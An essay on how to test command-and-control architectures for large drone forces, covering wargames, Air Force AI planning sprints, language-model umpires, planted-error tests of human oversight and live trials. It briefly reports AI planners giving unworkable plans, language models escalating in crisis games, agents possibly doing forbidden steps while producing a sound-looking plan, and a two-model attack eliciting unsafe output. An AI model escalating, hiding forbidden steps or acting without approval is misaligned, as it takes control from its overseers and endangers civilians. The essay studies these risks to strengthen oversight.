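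Each team should play both architectures. Because people improve with practice, half the teams should start with the hierarchy and half with auctions. If six teams play and the two architectures are equally good, all six teams would do better with the same one only about 3% of the time, so such a result is unlikely to be luck. A split of five to one or wider would happen about 22% of the time, so six teams are enough to detect only a large and consistent advantage.

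Red should be a team of people with their own aims, free to jam links, attack the command centre, set traps or wait. They should play against both architectures and know as much about one as the other. A script is cheaper and easier to repeat, but it cannot be confused or deceived, so a game against one can't show whether an architecture confuses the opponent.

White should record each decision and the player's reason for it, preferably before announcing the result, because people who know how a decision turned out tend to remember having expected it.

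Players also need to be able to challenge rulings. If White rules that a group lost contact behind a ridge, a player who has worked with radios may point out that the relay aircraft above the ridge would have kept the link open. If White accepts the objection, it has to apply the correction to both architectures. A list of disputed rulings is useful afterwards, because a ranking of the architectures is weak if it depends on one of them.

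The adjudication should also cover harm to civilians. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) cites a hypothesis that highly abstract, computer-assisted games lead to more escalation because they hide the ethical consequences of conflict. If White counts only destroyed launchers and lost aircraft, the architecture that makes it easiest to check for civilians will look slow.

### Three games with many small units

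Clark and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a research institute, ran the three games most relevant to this choice for their 2020 study of mosaic warfare. Each was set in about 2035, and Red was stronger in each game than in the one before. In the first, Blue evacuated civilians from the Democratic Republic of Congo and supported its government against Red forces trying to overthrow it. In the second, a regional power attacked American allies. In the third, Blue had to weaken a network of radars, missiles and aircraft in Tanzania and Kenya, and Red supported the network with ships and submarines in the western Indian Ocean.

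Two Blue teams worked separately on the same problem, with forces of about equal overall strength. The conventional team had the force that current Pentagon plans would produce and used a staff process like today's. Its commanders set a strategy, and its planners chose the units and tactics by hand.

The mosaic team had many smaller units and a different command process. A command cell set the strategy, divided the missions or areas among three planning cells, and decided which cell got the large ships and aircraft. Each planning cell had a third of the small units and its own copy of the planning software, called the Controller.

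A planning cell used a typed task order to specify what it wanted done, where, when, with what priority and at how much risk. It could also adjust its estimate of Red's strength and its preference for crewed or uncrewed units. The software then matched units to commanders according to which communications links were working, as in context-centric command, and auctioned the tasks in order of priority. The planners chose from three courses of action, each covering all the tasks. If they liked none, they could change the task order and run the software again. They could not assemble their own plan, because Clark and colleagues wanted to stop them from falling back on familiar tactics.

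White entered each team's moves into a deterministic model, which always gives the same result for the same inputs. This let the researchers replay turns afterwards with different choices. Each turn covered two to six hours of the imagined conflict, and teams could play at their own pace.

The mosaic planning cells issued orders sooner than the conventional team, and their planning times varied less. Players regarded the software's proposals as "85 percent solutions" and spent their time finishing them, while the conventional team had to build its plans from scratch. The mosaic team also carried out more simultaneous actions in the second and third games.

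In the third game, both teams chose to attack quickly in many places at once. The mosaic team started that way, accepted losses among its small units, concentrated on the main missile sites and then spread out again. It achieved its objectives in two of the game's three phases and spent the last one searching for the remaining launchers and radars. The conventional team lost large, expensive units early and had to switch to one operation at a time. It took so long to plan its fifth turn that it had no time for a sixth, and it never achieved its objectives. The mosaic team lost more platforms, but they cost less than a third as much as the ones the conventional team lost.

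### What else could explain the result

The teams differed in both their forces and their command processes, so the games tested only two of the four possible combinations.

| | Staff plans by hand | Software proposes plans |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional force | Conventional team | Not tested |
| Many small units | Not tested | Mosaic team |

The low cost of the losses was probably due more to the small units than to the command process, but either could have made planning faster. Clark and colleagues suggest that the conventional team might have planned faster with a tool for predicting its forces' performance, though it would still have had to choose the forces by hand. Playing the two missing combinations of units and command process would show how much of the advantage a force could get by changing only its command process.

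The mosaic team also had more people. Clark and colleagues made it larger so that more participants could try the new process. They acknowledge that the extra people may have let the team consider more tasks, and that the smaller conventional team may have found it easier to agree. These effects could partly cancel out, but the games provide no way to tell.

Another difficulty is that the games penalised slow decisions. According to the designers' account in OR/MS Today, White made a team's units less effective the longer the team took to choose its course of action. The penalty reached 40%, and in a few cases it caused a larger force with better characteristics to lose.

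Under Lanchester's square law, a force that loses 40% of its effectiveness needs about 129 machines to match 100. A slow team with 125 equally good machines would lose to a prompt team with 100, and the prompt team would have 25 left. Players learn from such a rule that speed matters, but the designers had already decided that it did. The account dates from early 2019, while the series was still under way. If the third game kept the rule, the conventional team's long turns weakened its force as well as delaying it.

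The software may also have had an advantage because it scored the mosaic team's plans in much the same way as White judged them. The Controller gave each plan the team could choose a score based partly on Lanchester's equations. The designers write that the adjudication used the same fundamental ideas, but with the true situation instead of the players' estimates. An analyst could check for this advantage by judging the same moves again with a different kind of model.

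Red followed a script, which White changed when it thought Red would respond differently. The script matters because one of the main claims for mosaic warfare is that a force with many possible combinations confuses the opponent. Clark and colleagues counted the ways in which each force's sensors, command posts and weapons could work together, and the mosaic forces scored much higher. But an opponent who can jam the links between ten sensors, five command posts and ten weapons doesn't have to work out which of the 500 possible combinations it will face. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that the games did not show whether complexity harmed Red's decisions, and recommend a live Red for future games.

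Clark and colleagues also assumed that engineers had solved the main problems of logistics, communications, AI planning and autonomous machines. Red could jam radios, but every unit could exchange messages with others of a different make, and at least one unit in a mosaic force could reach the commander from time to time. Large platforms carried the small units forward, or the units were already nearby. These assumptions helped the mosaic team more, because a conventional force depends less on most of these things.

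In the third game, the conventional team narrowed the gap in simultaneous actions without any new software. Some of its players had returned from earlier games, and they let subordinate crewed units work out more of the details, as mission command recommends. The gap therefore seems to have come partly from how much each team delegated. When losses mounted, the team had to pay more attention to tactics again, and its planning slowed. A conventional force that delegates heavily from the beginning would be a tougher and fairer test of the mosaic force.

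The three games are good evidence that officers can use this kind of planning software to plan quickly, but weak evidence that its command architecture wins battles, because many other things differed and each game was played only once.

### Games against a live Red

Officers studying at Marine Corps University played two further series of games, with live opponents and more repetitions. *Mosaic Warfare: Small and Scalable are Beautiful* (Jensen and Paschkewitz, 2019) describes both series. Jensen and Paschkewitz have a stake in mosaic warfare. Paschkewitz managed the study of it for DARPA and led the programme that supplied a planning tool for the second series, and Jensen taught at the university.

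The first series had 12 games. Blue, outnumbered five to one, had to delay a Red motorised brigade until help arrived. In the first six games, Blue had a conventional Marine battalion with a small aviation detachment. In the next six, it had a force of comparable combat power in which half the systems were uncrewed. Different people played Red and Blue each time. In all six games with the mixed force, Blue broke Red's formation into smaller, less connected groups.

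Jensen and Paschkewitz don't report how the six conventional games ended, so there is nothing to compare this with. If the conventional force had succeeded in three of its six games, a gap that wide would arise by luck about 18% of the time between two equally good forces. The conventional games also all came first, so any improvement in how the staff ran the games would have favoured the mixed force. Alternating the two forces would have avoided this.

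The second series provides more evidence about command. Teams of two to five officers played 30 one-hour games in a tournament set in a city, where a light infantry company raced a larger mechanised one to seize important ground. The teams had to manage uncrewed systems and their own radio emissions, which the other side could detect. Adding more uncrewed systems tended to overwhelm small command teams, and even a simplified display of the radio spectrum often overwhelmed most players. Teams that could not keep up went back to conventional tactics and fought for buildings with heavy losses.

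The teams that made full use of the force usually included an electronic warfare or communications specialist, so a fair comparison between teams has to match skills as well as headcount. The result also suggests a limit to the three earlier games, whose players mostly dealt with software proposals and could leave the details to an imagined machine. When officers had to handle some of those details themselves, having more machines became a burden as well as an advantage.

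### The Air Force's planning sprints

Since 2025, the US Air Force has run experiments that better isolate the effect of planning software. In the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), software developers spend about two weeks with the officers who manage air battles, building tools for one kind of decision. The officers try the tools in a simulated battle, and analysts compare their results with those of people working without the tools.

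The official figures come from Henley's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (2025) and *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, and from the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025).

| Experiment in 2025 | Decision | Speed with software | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April | Which actions are possible, permissible and desirable | Average decision time fell to a seventh | Three times as many valid solutions, with errors on a par with people's |
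| DASH 2, July | Which weapon suits a target | Under ten seconds | Accuracy on a par with people's |
| DASH 3 | A full course of action | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes for people | 97% viable for the best tool, 48% for people |

The gain in speed is too large for practice or luck to explain, but its exact size is less certain. In DASH 1, the officers worked through one scenario without the tools and then similar ones with them, so they had already had some practice by the time they used the tools. Having half the crews start with the tools would have separated the effect of the tools from the effect of practice.

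The quality figures call for more caution because the 97% in DASH 3 is for the best of the tools from seven teams, while the 48% is for people in general. The release also doesn't give the number of plans evaluated or the criteria for a viable plan.

Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team behind the series, gave a less favorable account of DASH 2 in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The software produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while the people produced three in 16 minutes, but not all of the software's plans were workable. A plan might, for example, use a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. The DASH 3 simulation could not fully include weather, so staff manually announced its effects, such as the closure of an airfield. The high score in DASH 3 is therefore weaker evidence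 about the kind of mistake Claude described.

Having many options can also make checking harder. In DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. In one case, 70% of a tool's recommendations were valid, and changing one algorithm would have raised the figure above 90%. At 70%, 1,800 of 6,000 solutions would be invalid, and at 90%, 600 still would be. Looking at all 6,000 for ten seconds each would take a person nearly 17 hours. In practice, people would look only at the top few, so the rule that ranks the options would determine most of what the commander saw.

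In May 2026 the Air Force combined three kinds of decision in a larger experiment called MASH, using software from different teams for each step. Henley's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* reported that one captain's team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task and, a week later, could complete five or six in that time. This is one team's impression after a week of practice, and DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reported that the data analysis was still under way.

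When tools are linked, an error in one step can spoil the next. If each of three steps is right 90% of the time, independently, and nobody corrects errors between steps, the chain is right only 73% of the time. At 97% for each step, it is right 91% of the time. Evaluators therefore need to score the finished plan as well as each tool.

The July 2026 experiment moved towards harder conditions. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley describes a mixed crew under a Space Force officer, with baseline runs and runs with the tools. The rules of engagement, which set out when forces may attack, could change mid-scenario. This is a good test of oversight, because someone has to notice if a previously acceptable plan is now forbidden. The release gives no performance figures.

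DASH compares staffs with and without planning software, one of the comparisons missing from the three mosaic games. It does not compare central with distributed control of the machines that carry out the plan. Its results suggest that software may remove much of the planning delay from a centralised architecture, but people would still need time to judge what the software proposes.

### Language models as umpires and players

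Language models can also speed up the games themselves. Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* describes an exercise on 12 November 2025 in which a language model was the umpire. Two groups of 16 officers entered each unit's location, task and purpose in a spreadsheet. The model had access to the scenario, military doctrine and tables of hit probabilities, and it returned a written ruling on losses, positions, fuel and new intelligence.

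The two groups completed nine turns in under three hours, while groups working by hand completed one or two in the same time. The article reports this as a fivefold increase. If nine is the total for both groups, as its wording suggests, each completed four or five turns, or two to five times as many as by hand. That still helps a lot in comparing architectures. A game of five 20-minute turns takes less than two hours, so one team could play two architectures in a day. By hand, the same game would take at least seven and a half hours.

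The article also equates the nine turns with 900 turns played by hand, because the model repeated the random calculations hundreds of times within each turn. Those repetitions can reduce the effect of luck on a ruling, but they contain no new decisions by commanders, so the exercise still provided only nine turns of evidence about how people command.

The officers questioned the rulings and corrected several. They raised enemy effectiveness when the model underestimated a missile attack, and stopped it from moving supply units that nobody had ordered to move. The model also identified a coming fuel shortage at a forward base that the officers had missed. Earlier versions of the system, which lacked these structured inputs and checks, had failed to keep track of the situation or had unacceptably favoured Blue.

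Each check took 60 to 90 seconds, and a typical ruling was 800 to 1,200 words long. Reading 1,000 words at an ordinary pace takes about four minutes, so nobody could have read the whole ruling during a check. Officers could divide it by speciality, but then they might all miss an error that involved both fuel and missiles.

In a wargame meant to compare architectures, bias towards one of them is more dangerous than bias towards Blue. Language models have learned from many documents that call distributed forces resilient, so a model might rule that a force survived jamming because the order described it as distributed. White can reduce this risk by removing the architecture's name from the moves, asking for several rulings on the same move, and having human umpires judge a sample independently. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) in turn applies traditional umpiring practices to AI systems that grade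 other AI systems.

An AI model can also fill a role outside the two competing teams. Small Wars Journal's *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (2026) describes staff college faculty using one as the headquarters above the students. This would help in tests of mission command, where players need a superior who can answer questions or be out of reach.

Replacing human players with language models is harder to justify. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared 214 national security experts with language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the models' choices. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) found that personalities affected the outcome in a game where players wrote their own plans instead of choosing from fixed options. However, it tested each combination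 of personalities only 20 times and cautioned against relying on the raw probabilities. A model's ability to imitate different commanders may therefore depend on the form of the game.

The choice of model also affects the results. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which five models played the leaders of eight countries and all were prone to sudden escalation. It also summarises a study in which one model escalated far more than another in the same scenarios. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the rankings are out of date, but researchers still have to try more than one model before they attribute a result to an architecture.

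According to RealClearWire's *The Machines Are Here* (2025), the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory has developed a system intended to play thousands of wargames on a desktop computer. Such games can help find loopholes in the rules, or plans for Red that deserve a closer look. Without human players, they can't show whether a tired lieutenant would understand the command architecture.

### When players trust a plan too easily

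The designers of the mosaic games expected players to distrust the Controller and had contingency plans in case of a revolt against it. Instead, the players readily accepted its recommendations, which greatly surprised the designers. Some players credited the software with features it did not have.

The Controller was a simple set of rules, not a true AI, and its designers built it to always return a feasible plan, which satisfied the constraints but could still be bad. Clark and colleagues report that the software had very simplified information about the units, and that players tended to accept the proposed forces and tactics "without significant question or analysis". Players also focused on the software's score when choosing among the three options, although the score did not truly measure what the force could do.

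This is a sign of trust, and people won't use such a system unless they trust it. It is also a warning about oversight, because people don't check for things they think the software has already checked. A supervisor who believes that the planning software keeps attacks away from clinics, when it has no map of clinics, may approve a strike beside one without looking, and the strike will be recorded as approved by a person.

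The players often doubted plans that combined units in unfamiliar ways, and asked how the units would communicate and why each was necessary. The game's software could not explain this. Good explanations would help people find faults in a plan, but a fluent explanation might make a bad plan more convincing, so researchers have to test explanations as well as plans.

*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a more direct example of misplaced trust. In a game at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025, a team consulted Donovan, a Scale AI system running OpenAI's GPT-4o. Donovan's first plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. Thirty minutes into play, the team realised the plan was flawed, yet one member still deferred to it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team was slow to change the plan and nearly lost.

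Psychologists call this anchoring, which means staying too close to the first answer one sees. These players did so even though they had noticed the error. An architecture in which a person approves every plan relies on that person both to find any fault and to act on it.

Wilcox and Metcalf also describe an exercise on 1 July 2025 about a Chinese cyber-attack. The students never considered Taiwan, and the software did not suggest it. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude from this that generative AI cannot, by design, reason about situations without precedent, but one omission by an older model is far too little evidence, particularly when neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned Taiwan. The students did not simply follow the software, since their final proposal was much less aggressive than its first recommendation.

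Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and newer models will make fewer mistakes like the one in the July game. Fewer mistakes may make anchoring worse, since people have less reason to doubt a planner that is nearly always right. Wilcox and Metcalf recommend that people think about a problem before consulting the software. A wargame could test this by having half the players write a rough plan first and comparing how many of the software's errors each half catches.

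### Testing oversight with planted errors

A wargame can measure how many bad plans people catch if the researchers plant some. In a game with the force of 100 aircraft, they might alter 30 strike proposals, five in each of these ways:

- The picture of the target is several hours old.
- The target is east of the river, outside the commander's limits.
- Another map layer shows a clinic beside it.
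- The approval has expired.
- A second group is already attacking the same vehicle.
- The "launcher" in the picture is a lorry.

Each error must be one that a careful player could find with the information available. Otherwise, the test measures luck.

If the players catch all 30 errors, their true miss rate could still be about 10%. If they miss each error independently with probability m, the chance of catching all 30 is (1 − m)^30. This falls to 5% when m is 9.5%, so at 95% confidence the researchers can rule out only miss rates above 9.5%.

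| Planted errors, all caught | Miss rate that is still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

With a miss rate of 10%, a force that generates 1,000 strike proposals, 50 of them wrong, would carry out five wrong strikes. The table's first row also applies to each kind of error separately. Players who catch all five expired approvals might still miss nearly half of such errors in the long run, so catching all 30 errors doesn't mean they reliably catch every kind. If they miss one of the 30, their long-run miss rate could be as high as about 15%.

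Planting errors at a realistic rate makes wargames long. If one proposal in 20 is wrong, players must review 600 proposals to encounter 30 errors, which takes ten hours at a minute each. Raising the share of errors to one in five cuts this to two and a half hours, but players who keep finding errors become more suspicious than they would be in a real operation. Several players can share the work, though one careless player may then account for most of the misses without this showing in the average.

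The correct proposals are also part of the test, because a player who rejects every proposal catches all 30 errors but makes the force useless.

To compare architectures, researchers should plant errors that are equally hard to spot in each and send proposals at the rate each architecture would really produce. A hierarchy might filter out some errors before they reach the commander, while a central planner might send them all to one overloaded person. The form of human authority also affects how many errors get through, because when proposals proceed unless vetoed, an error passes if nobody answers in time.

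Players should know that some of the software's proposals may be wrong, as they would in a real operation, but not how many or when. Some errors should come late in a long shift, after the software has been right for hours.

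## Live trials and the final choice

Live trials are too small and expensive to compare every architecture, but planners can use them to judge whether to trust the simulations and wargames behind that comparison.

### Predicting the trial first

Suppose planners can afford 20 flights with 12 of the 100 aircraft, one supervisor and a real jammer. Before the flights, analysts simulate exactly those conditions many times and record, for each measure, the range that contains 90% of the simulated results. If they waited until they knew the flight results, they could adjust a model with many settings to reproduce almost any result. The figures below are invented.

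| Measure | Predicted range | Trial result |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's time per decision | 25–35 seconds | 45 seconds |
| Time from request to answer | 35–55 seconds | 82 seconds |
| Share of time the supervisor is busy | 25–35% | 45% |
| Messages lost | 18–26% | 22% |
| Average length of a link outage | 1–2 seconds | 7 seconds |
| False launcher reports per flight | 1–3 | 2 |

The first three misses all occurred because the model assumed 30 seconds per decision, while the supervisor took 45. With 12 aircraft each sending a request every 20 minutes, the extra 15 seconds raises the average time to an answer from 43 seconds to 82. The error matters much more for a lieutenant with 35 aircraft, who could just keep up at 30 seconds per decision but would face an endlessly growing queue at 45. At the slower rate, the lieutenant could handle at most 26 aircraft.

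Doubling every delay in the model instead would fit the trial almost as well, but the doubled model would predict an answer after about eight minutes for the lieutenant with 35 aircraft, when many requests would never get one. Observers therefore need to time each part of the delay separately, so that analysts can correct the part that was wrong.

The model had the right average message loss, but it treated losses as independent when they came in bursts. This error would most distort the results for an architecture in which aircraft presume a silent neighbour dead. After correcting both faults, the analysts should rerun the comparison of architectures, because the ranking may change. They also need to test the corrected model on flights they didn't use to find the faults. They could use ten of the 20 flights to find faults and keep the other ten for this test.

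With six independent measures, even a perfect model would have a 47% chance of at least one result falling outside its 90% range. A narrow miss is therefore weak evidence against a model, but a seven-second outage is stronger evidence when the model predicted one or two seconds.

NATO's *C2 Agility* distinguishes verification, which checks that a program does what its designers intended, from validation, which checks that the design is correct enough for its purpose. A model might be good enough to rank two architectures but too crude to forecast how many launchers a force will find. *C2 Agility* also notes that real operations cover only the conditions that happened to occur. A trial with 12 aircraft is similarly limited, since it can't show what happens when 100 radios share the same frequencies.

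### What a trial should cover

Richard and colleagues' August 2026 paper on testing lists eight criteria for effective command and control. The right-hand column of this table applies them to the force of 100.

| Criterion | What observers could record |
|---|---|
| Information quality | The share of vehicles that the commander's map shows in the right place |
| Situational awareness | Whether the commander, asked during a pause, knows where each group is |
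| Understanding | Whether the commander realises that three separate trucks form a convoy |
| Shared awareness | Whether the group leaders' maps agree, including after a change of shift |
| Decision quality | The shares of good and bad proposals that people approve |
| Decision timeliness | The share of answers that arrive while they are still useful |
| Synchronisation | Searches or attacks that two groups duplicate |
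| Calibrated trust and oversight | Whether people rely on the software when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong |

The paper is about agentic AI, systems that pursue a goal over a series of steps, use other software, keep a memory and delegate work to other agents. Armed forces are already buying such systems. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which AI agents continuously scan intelligence and give commanders options. The Pentagon promised rigorous testing and oversight.

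These systems can behave differently each time, even from the same starting point, so one successful flight proves little. Richard and colleagues recommend repeating a task with the same model, settings, tools and starting memory to measure how much the results vary. They cite a finding that the reported effects of seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than this variation. An agent that keeps its memory between flights also changes from one flight to the next. A trial therefore needs one series of runs that resets the memory each time and another that lets it accumulate, as it would in service.

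Testing the parts separately isn't enough. In one cited experiment, an attacker who used two AI models together obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time, although each model alone complied less than 3% of the time. Evaluators of a drone force could plant an error in one agent's report and follow it through the others. They could also check whether doubts are passed on, since a doubtful sighting may reach the commander as fact after going through a group leader and a planner. The trial also has to record each agent's steps, because a final plan can look sound even if an agent did something forbidden while producing it.

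Richard and colleagues want testers to record when and why operators reject a recommendation. Together with planted errors, these records would help show whether people are still making the decisions.

The paper draws on 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and on about a dozen interviews. The problems it describes are inferences from how the systems and tests work, and many of the remedies it suggests are untested in military command. It identifies human supervision as the largest gap, so anyone planning a trial has to take that part from research on workload and error detection.

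### Project Convergence Capstone 6

In the largest recent trial, the US Army's 4th Infantry Division tested Next Generation Command and Control, a network for commanding a whole division. The trial took place in July 2026 at Fort Irwin, California, during an exercise called Project Convergence Capstone 6. The system carries data between units, stores it, and runs the applications that soldiers use to plan and fight.

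The division faced a live opposing regiment, the 11th Armored Cavalry. A modelling team of more than 100 people added simulated enemy forces, neighbouring friendly divisions and support from the corps above, according to Borgeson (2026), in *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits*. The simulated units sent messages over the real network, and the team could increase the traffic as needed. More than 100 assessors recorded the results.

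Planners could use the same method for the force of 100 by flying 12 aircraft and having a computer send the messages of the other 88. The trial would test the real network and supervisor under nearly the full load. It would not test whether 100 aircraft get in each other's way, and it would test their radios only if the simulated messages went out over the air.

The exercise was less demanding in its simulation of network failures, which matter most to the choice of architecture. A test with heavy traffic measures how much a network can carry, but an architecture that copes with it may still fail when jamming splits the force. Lieutenant Colonel Charles Timm, who led the simulations, told Borgeson that the Army was still developing its ability to simulate highly complex network failures. He hoped to have a fuller model of them by the next experiment. Combining models takes time because they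 can interact in unwanted ways.

On 29 July, in the week the exercise ended, the Army announced that the system was "ready to scale" and that the headquarters of I Corps would receive it later in the year. Major General Patrick Ellis, who commands the division, called it "functional but not optimized", according to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026). The Army reports that the system helps soldiers attack more targets in less time, but gives no figures for delay, link loss, workload or error. The exercise is good evidence that a division can operate with the new network in the desert, but it provides little evidence about who should assign tasks to uncrewed machines because it did not compare ways of assigning them.

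### Three drones, seven platforms

Tests with armed machines are much smaller. In early 2026, one soldier at an American range supervised three small attack drones as they struck separate targets at the same time with live warheads. According to the Polish technology site Chip.pl, this was probably the first documented lethal attack in which one person controlled several drones. The soldier gave general orders instead of steering. Auterion's Nemyx software ran on each drone and let the drones coordinate with each other.

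The test showed that the arrangement can work with live weapons, but Chip.pl gives no figures for workload or errors. If each of the three drones needed a 30-second decision every 20 minutes, the soldier would be busy 7.5% of the time, compared with 50% for the lieutenant with 20 aircraft. No queue of decisions would form, so the test couldn't show how the soldier would handle one.

According to Chip.pl, a drone that loses all contact with its operator will still try to complete its task, so nobody can call off the attack. That may be acceptable for a fixed target that a person approved a minute earlier, but it is riskier when the target is a vehicle that can drive away. A trial should cut the link after approval, move a civilian vehicle to the target and record whether the drone breaks off the attack.

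At an American naval experiment in Key West, Florida, one operator used software called Legion to command air and sea machines from finding a target to assessing the damage. Swarm Aero (2026), the company that makes Legion, reports that the software controlled seven different platforms and that all three live shots hit. With three shots, the true hit rate could be as low as 37%, at 95% confidence. The company also says that operators can use Legion after a few hours with it. That claim would be useful to test, because both commanders in the OFFSET study had worked on their system for years.

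The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator competition should eventually provide better evidence, but the Pentagon has not yet published any results.

The Pentagon is buying far larger forces. It delivered more than 1,300 attack drones and over 100 uncrewed vessels to its Middle East command in 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* (2026). Its Drone Dominance programme, which buys cheap attack drones through competitive trials, is meant to increase production from 30,000 to 150,000 drones per phase, according to UAS Vision's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway*. A commander would use only a fraction of these at once, but even a force of 100 would have 33 times as many drones as the live-fire test.

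Drone Dominance could help fill the gap in evidence about human operators. According to Autonomy Global's *Fly, Rinse, Repeat*, the organisers planned to formally measure operators' mental workload in the second phase and to include less experienced pilots. Some of the best-performing drones in the first phase trailed a fibre-optic cable, which let operators keep control when radio signals were weak. Trials are useful for finding such alternatives. A planner who had compared only radio-controlled forces might have accepted that jamming would inevitably cut off human control.

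### Averages and regret

After correcting their models, analysts still have to choose among architectures that each do well in different conditions. The scores in this table are invented and represent the percentage of missions that succeed with good, degraded and lost links.

| Architecture | Good | Degraded | Lost | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 90 | 50 | 10 | 50.0 | 50 |
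| Hierarchical | 80 | 70 | 40 | 63.3 | 20 |
| Distributed | 65 | 68 | 60 | 64.3 | 25 |

Distributed control has the highest average score, but only by one point. If the scores came from a simulation, analysts would need about 34,000 runs of each architecture to be reasonably sure of detecting a difference that small, and no series of live flights could detect it.

The average also treats the three conditions as equally likely. If links are degraded in a third of missions, the hierarchy overtakes distributed control when planners expect to lose the links in 30% of missions instead of 33%. Few planners could estimate an opponent's jamming precisely enough to tell those two figures apart. Central control beats both if links are good in more than about 71% of missions and the rest divide evenly between degraded and lost.

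Planners can calculate regret without these probabilities. An option's regret in a given condition is how many points it scores below the best option for that condition. With good links, the best score is 90, so the hierarchy's regret is 10 and distributed control's is 25. With degraded links, the hierarchy is the best option and distributed control's regret is 2. With lost links, distributed control is the best option and the hierarchy's regret is 20. A planner who wants the smallest worst-case regret therefore chooses the hierarchy, whose largest regret is 20, compared with 25 for distributed control.

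This rule suits a planner who expects to answer for a bad choice and has no idea which condition will occur. However, its result depends on which options are on the list. Removing central control from the list lowers the best score with good links from 90 to 80. Distributed control's largest regret then drops to 15 while the hierarchy's stays at 20, so the choice switches to distributed control even though neither option's scores have changed. Planners should therefore remove every unacceptable option before they calculate regret.

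### Applying the oversight standard first

A minimum standard of human oversight can rule out an option regardless of its score. Suppose the standard requires that a person approve every attack, that approvers catch at least 90% of bad proposals, and that an abort order reach every aircraft in contact within ten seconds. If distributed control scores 60 with lost links only because its aircraft attack without approval when they can't reach anyone, that version fails the standard.

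The hierarchy then wins by either method. Its average is 63.3 against 50 for central control, and its largest regret is 10 against 30. The designers of the distributed force could submit a new version that is limited to searching when it has no link. If this limit cut its score with lost links from 60 to 35, its average would be 56, still behind the hierarchy. The distributed force's original one-point lead came entirely from attacks that the commander had not authorised.

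Central control would also fail the standard if it sent every proposal to one overloaded person who caught only 70% of the bad ones, even though a human would formally be in charge. If every architecture fails, planners need to add supervisors, improve communication links or choose a less ambitious mission rather than lower the standard.

Planners also need evidence that an option passes. Catching 30 out of 30 planted errors would only just be enough for the 90% requirement.

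### Changing architecture as conditions change

A force might avoid the compromise by using central control while its links are good and a hierarchy when they are not. NATO's researchers call this ability command-and-control agility. It includes both the range of conditions each architecture can handle and how well the force can switch between architectures. To switch, a force has to recognise that a change in conditions matters, know which architecture now suits it, and make the transition.

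Delay at any of these steps can leave a force with the wrong architecture for a while. Switching is more urgent when links fail under central control, because the force may stop working at once. If links recover while the force is using a hierarchy, it can keep working less efficiently and switch back to central control later.

The NATO group tested its ideas with six simulations from the United States, Portugal, Canada, Britain and Italy. The scenarios included pirates off the Horn of Africa, a failing state and a search for facts about a terrorist attack. The group compared up to five command arrangements, ranging from organisations that act separately to a highly decentralised "edge" organisation. It concluded that more networked arrangements can cope with a wider range of circumstances but do not work well in some, so choosing the most networked arrangement does not guarantee success.

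Some details of the simulations make individual comparisons hard to interpret. In the British one, units that shared information and pooled their artillery also had looser rules for opening fire, to represent their greater certainty about targets, so any advantage could have come partly from those rules. One of the terrorism simulations defined success differently for different arrangements. One arrangement succeeded if its single coordinator found the answer, while an edge organisation succeeded if the most common answer among its members was right. Combining the six simulations reduces the effect of a flaw in any one of them, but not the effect of an assumption they all share.

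For a planner, the group's most important assumption is that a force could switch perfectly between command arrangements. The benefit it calculated for having several arrangements available is therefore an upper limit. A later NATO research plan says that the ability to use several arrangements has "the potential" to increase agility, and reports that commanders responded by asking what they should do to improve it.

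### Human teams in ELICIT

In some of NATO's simulations, software agents played ELICIT, a game that researchers had designed for people. The name is short for Experimental Laboratory for Investigating Collaboration, Information-sharing and Trust. Players have to work out who will carry out a fictional terrorist attack, what the target is, and where and when it will happen.

Nissen and Leweling (2010), in *Knowledge Sharing as a Contingency in the Design of Counterterrorism Organizations*, describe an experiment with 68 people in four teams of 17. Most were graduate students, and all had military or government service. Each game had 68 facts. Each player received two at the start, one after five minutes and one after ten, so nobody could solve the problem alone or before the last facts arrived. Players could send facts to one another or post them on a shared screen, but were not allowed to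 talk.

The hierarchy had one leader over four subordinate leaders, each responsible for one of the four questions and for three analysts. The edge organisation had no assigned leaders. Each team played four sessions with different facts, and the software recorded how quickly and accurately each person answered. One team was always a hierarchy and another always an edge organisation. The third played two sessions as a hierarchy and then two as an edge organisation. The fourth did the reverse, which helps balance out the effect of practice.

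The two teams that never changed form are harder to compare, because a difference between them might come from the 17 people in each. The other two teams changed form between sessions, with time to read new instructions. A force under jamming would have to switch in the middle of a task, and the design can't measure how much that disrupts a team.

Researchers used ELICIT data from human teams in several countries to measure who actually decided, who dealt with whom and who had the information. Surprisingly, teams assigned to a hierarchy worked in broadly the same way as teams assigned to an edge organisation. In other ELICIT experiments, the effect of an organisation's design depended strongly on how much its members trusted each other. A trial therefore has to record what people do as well as which architecture the commander ordered.

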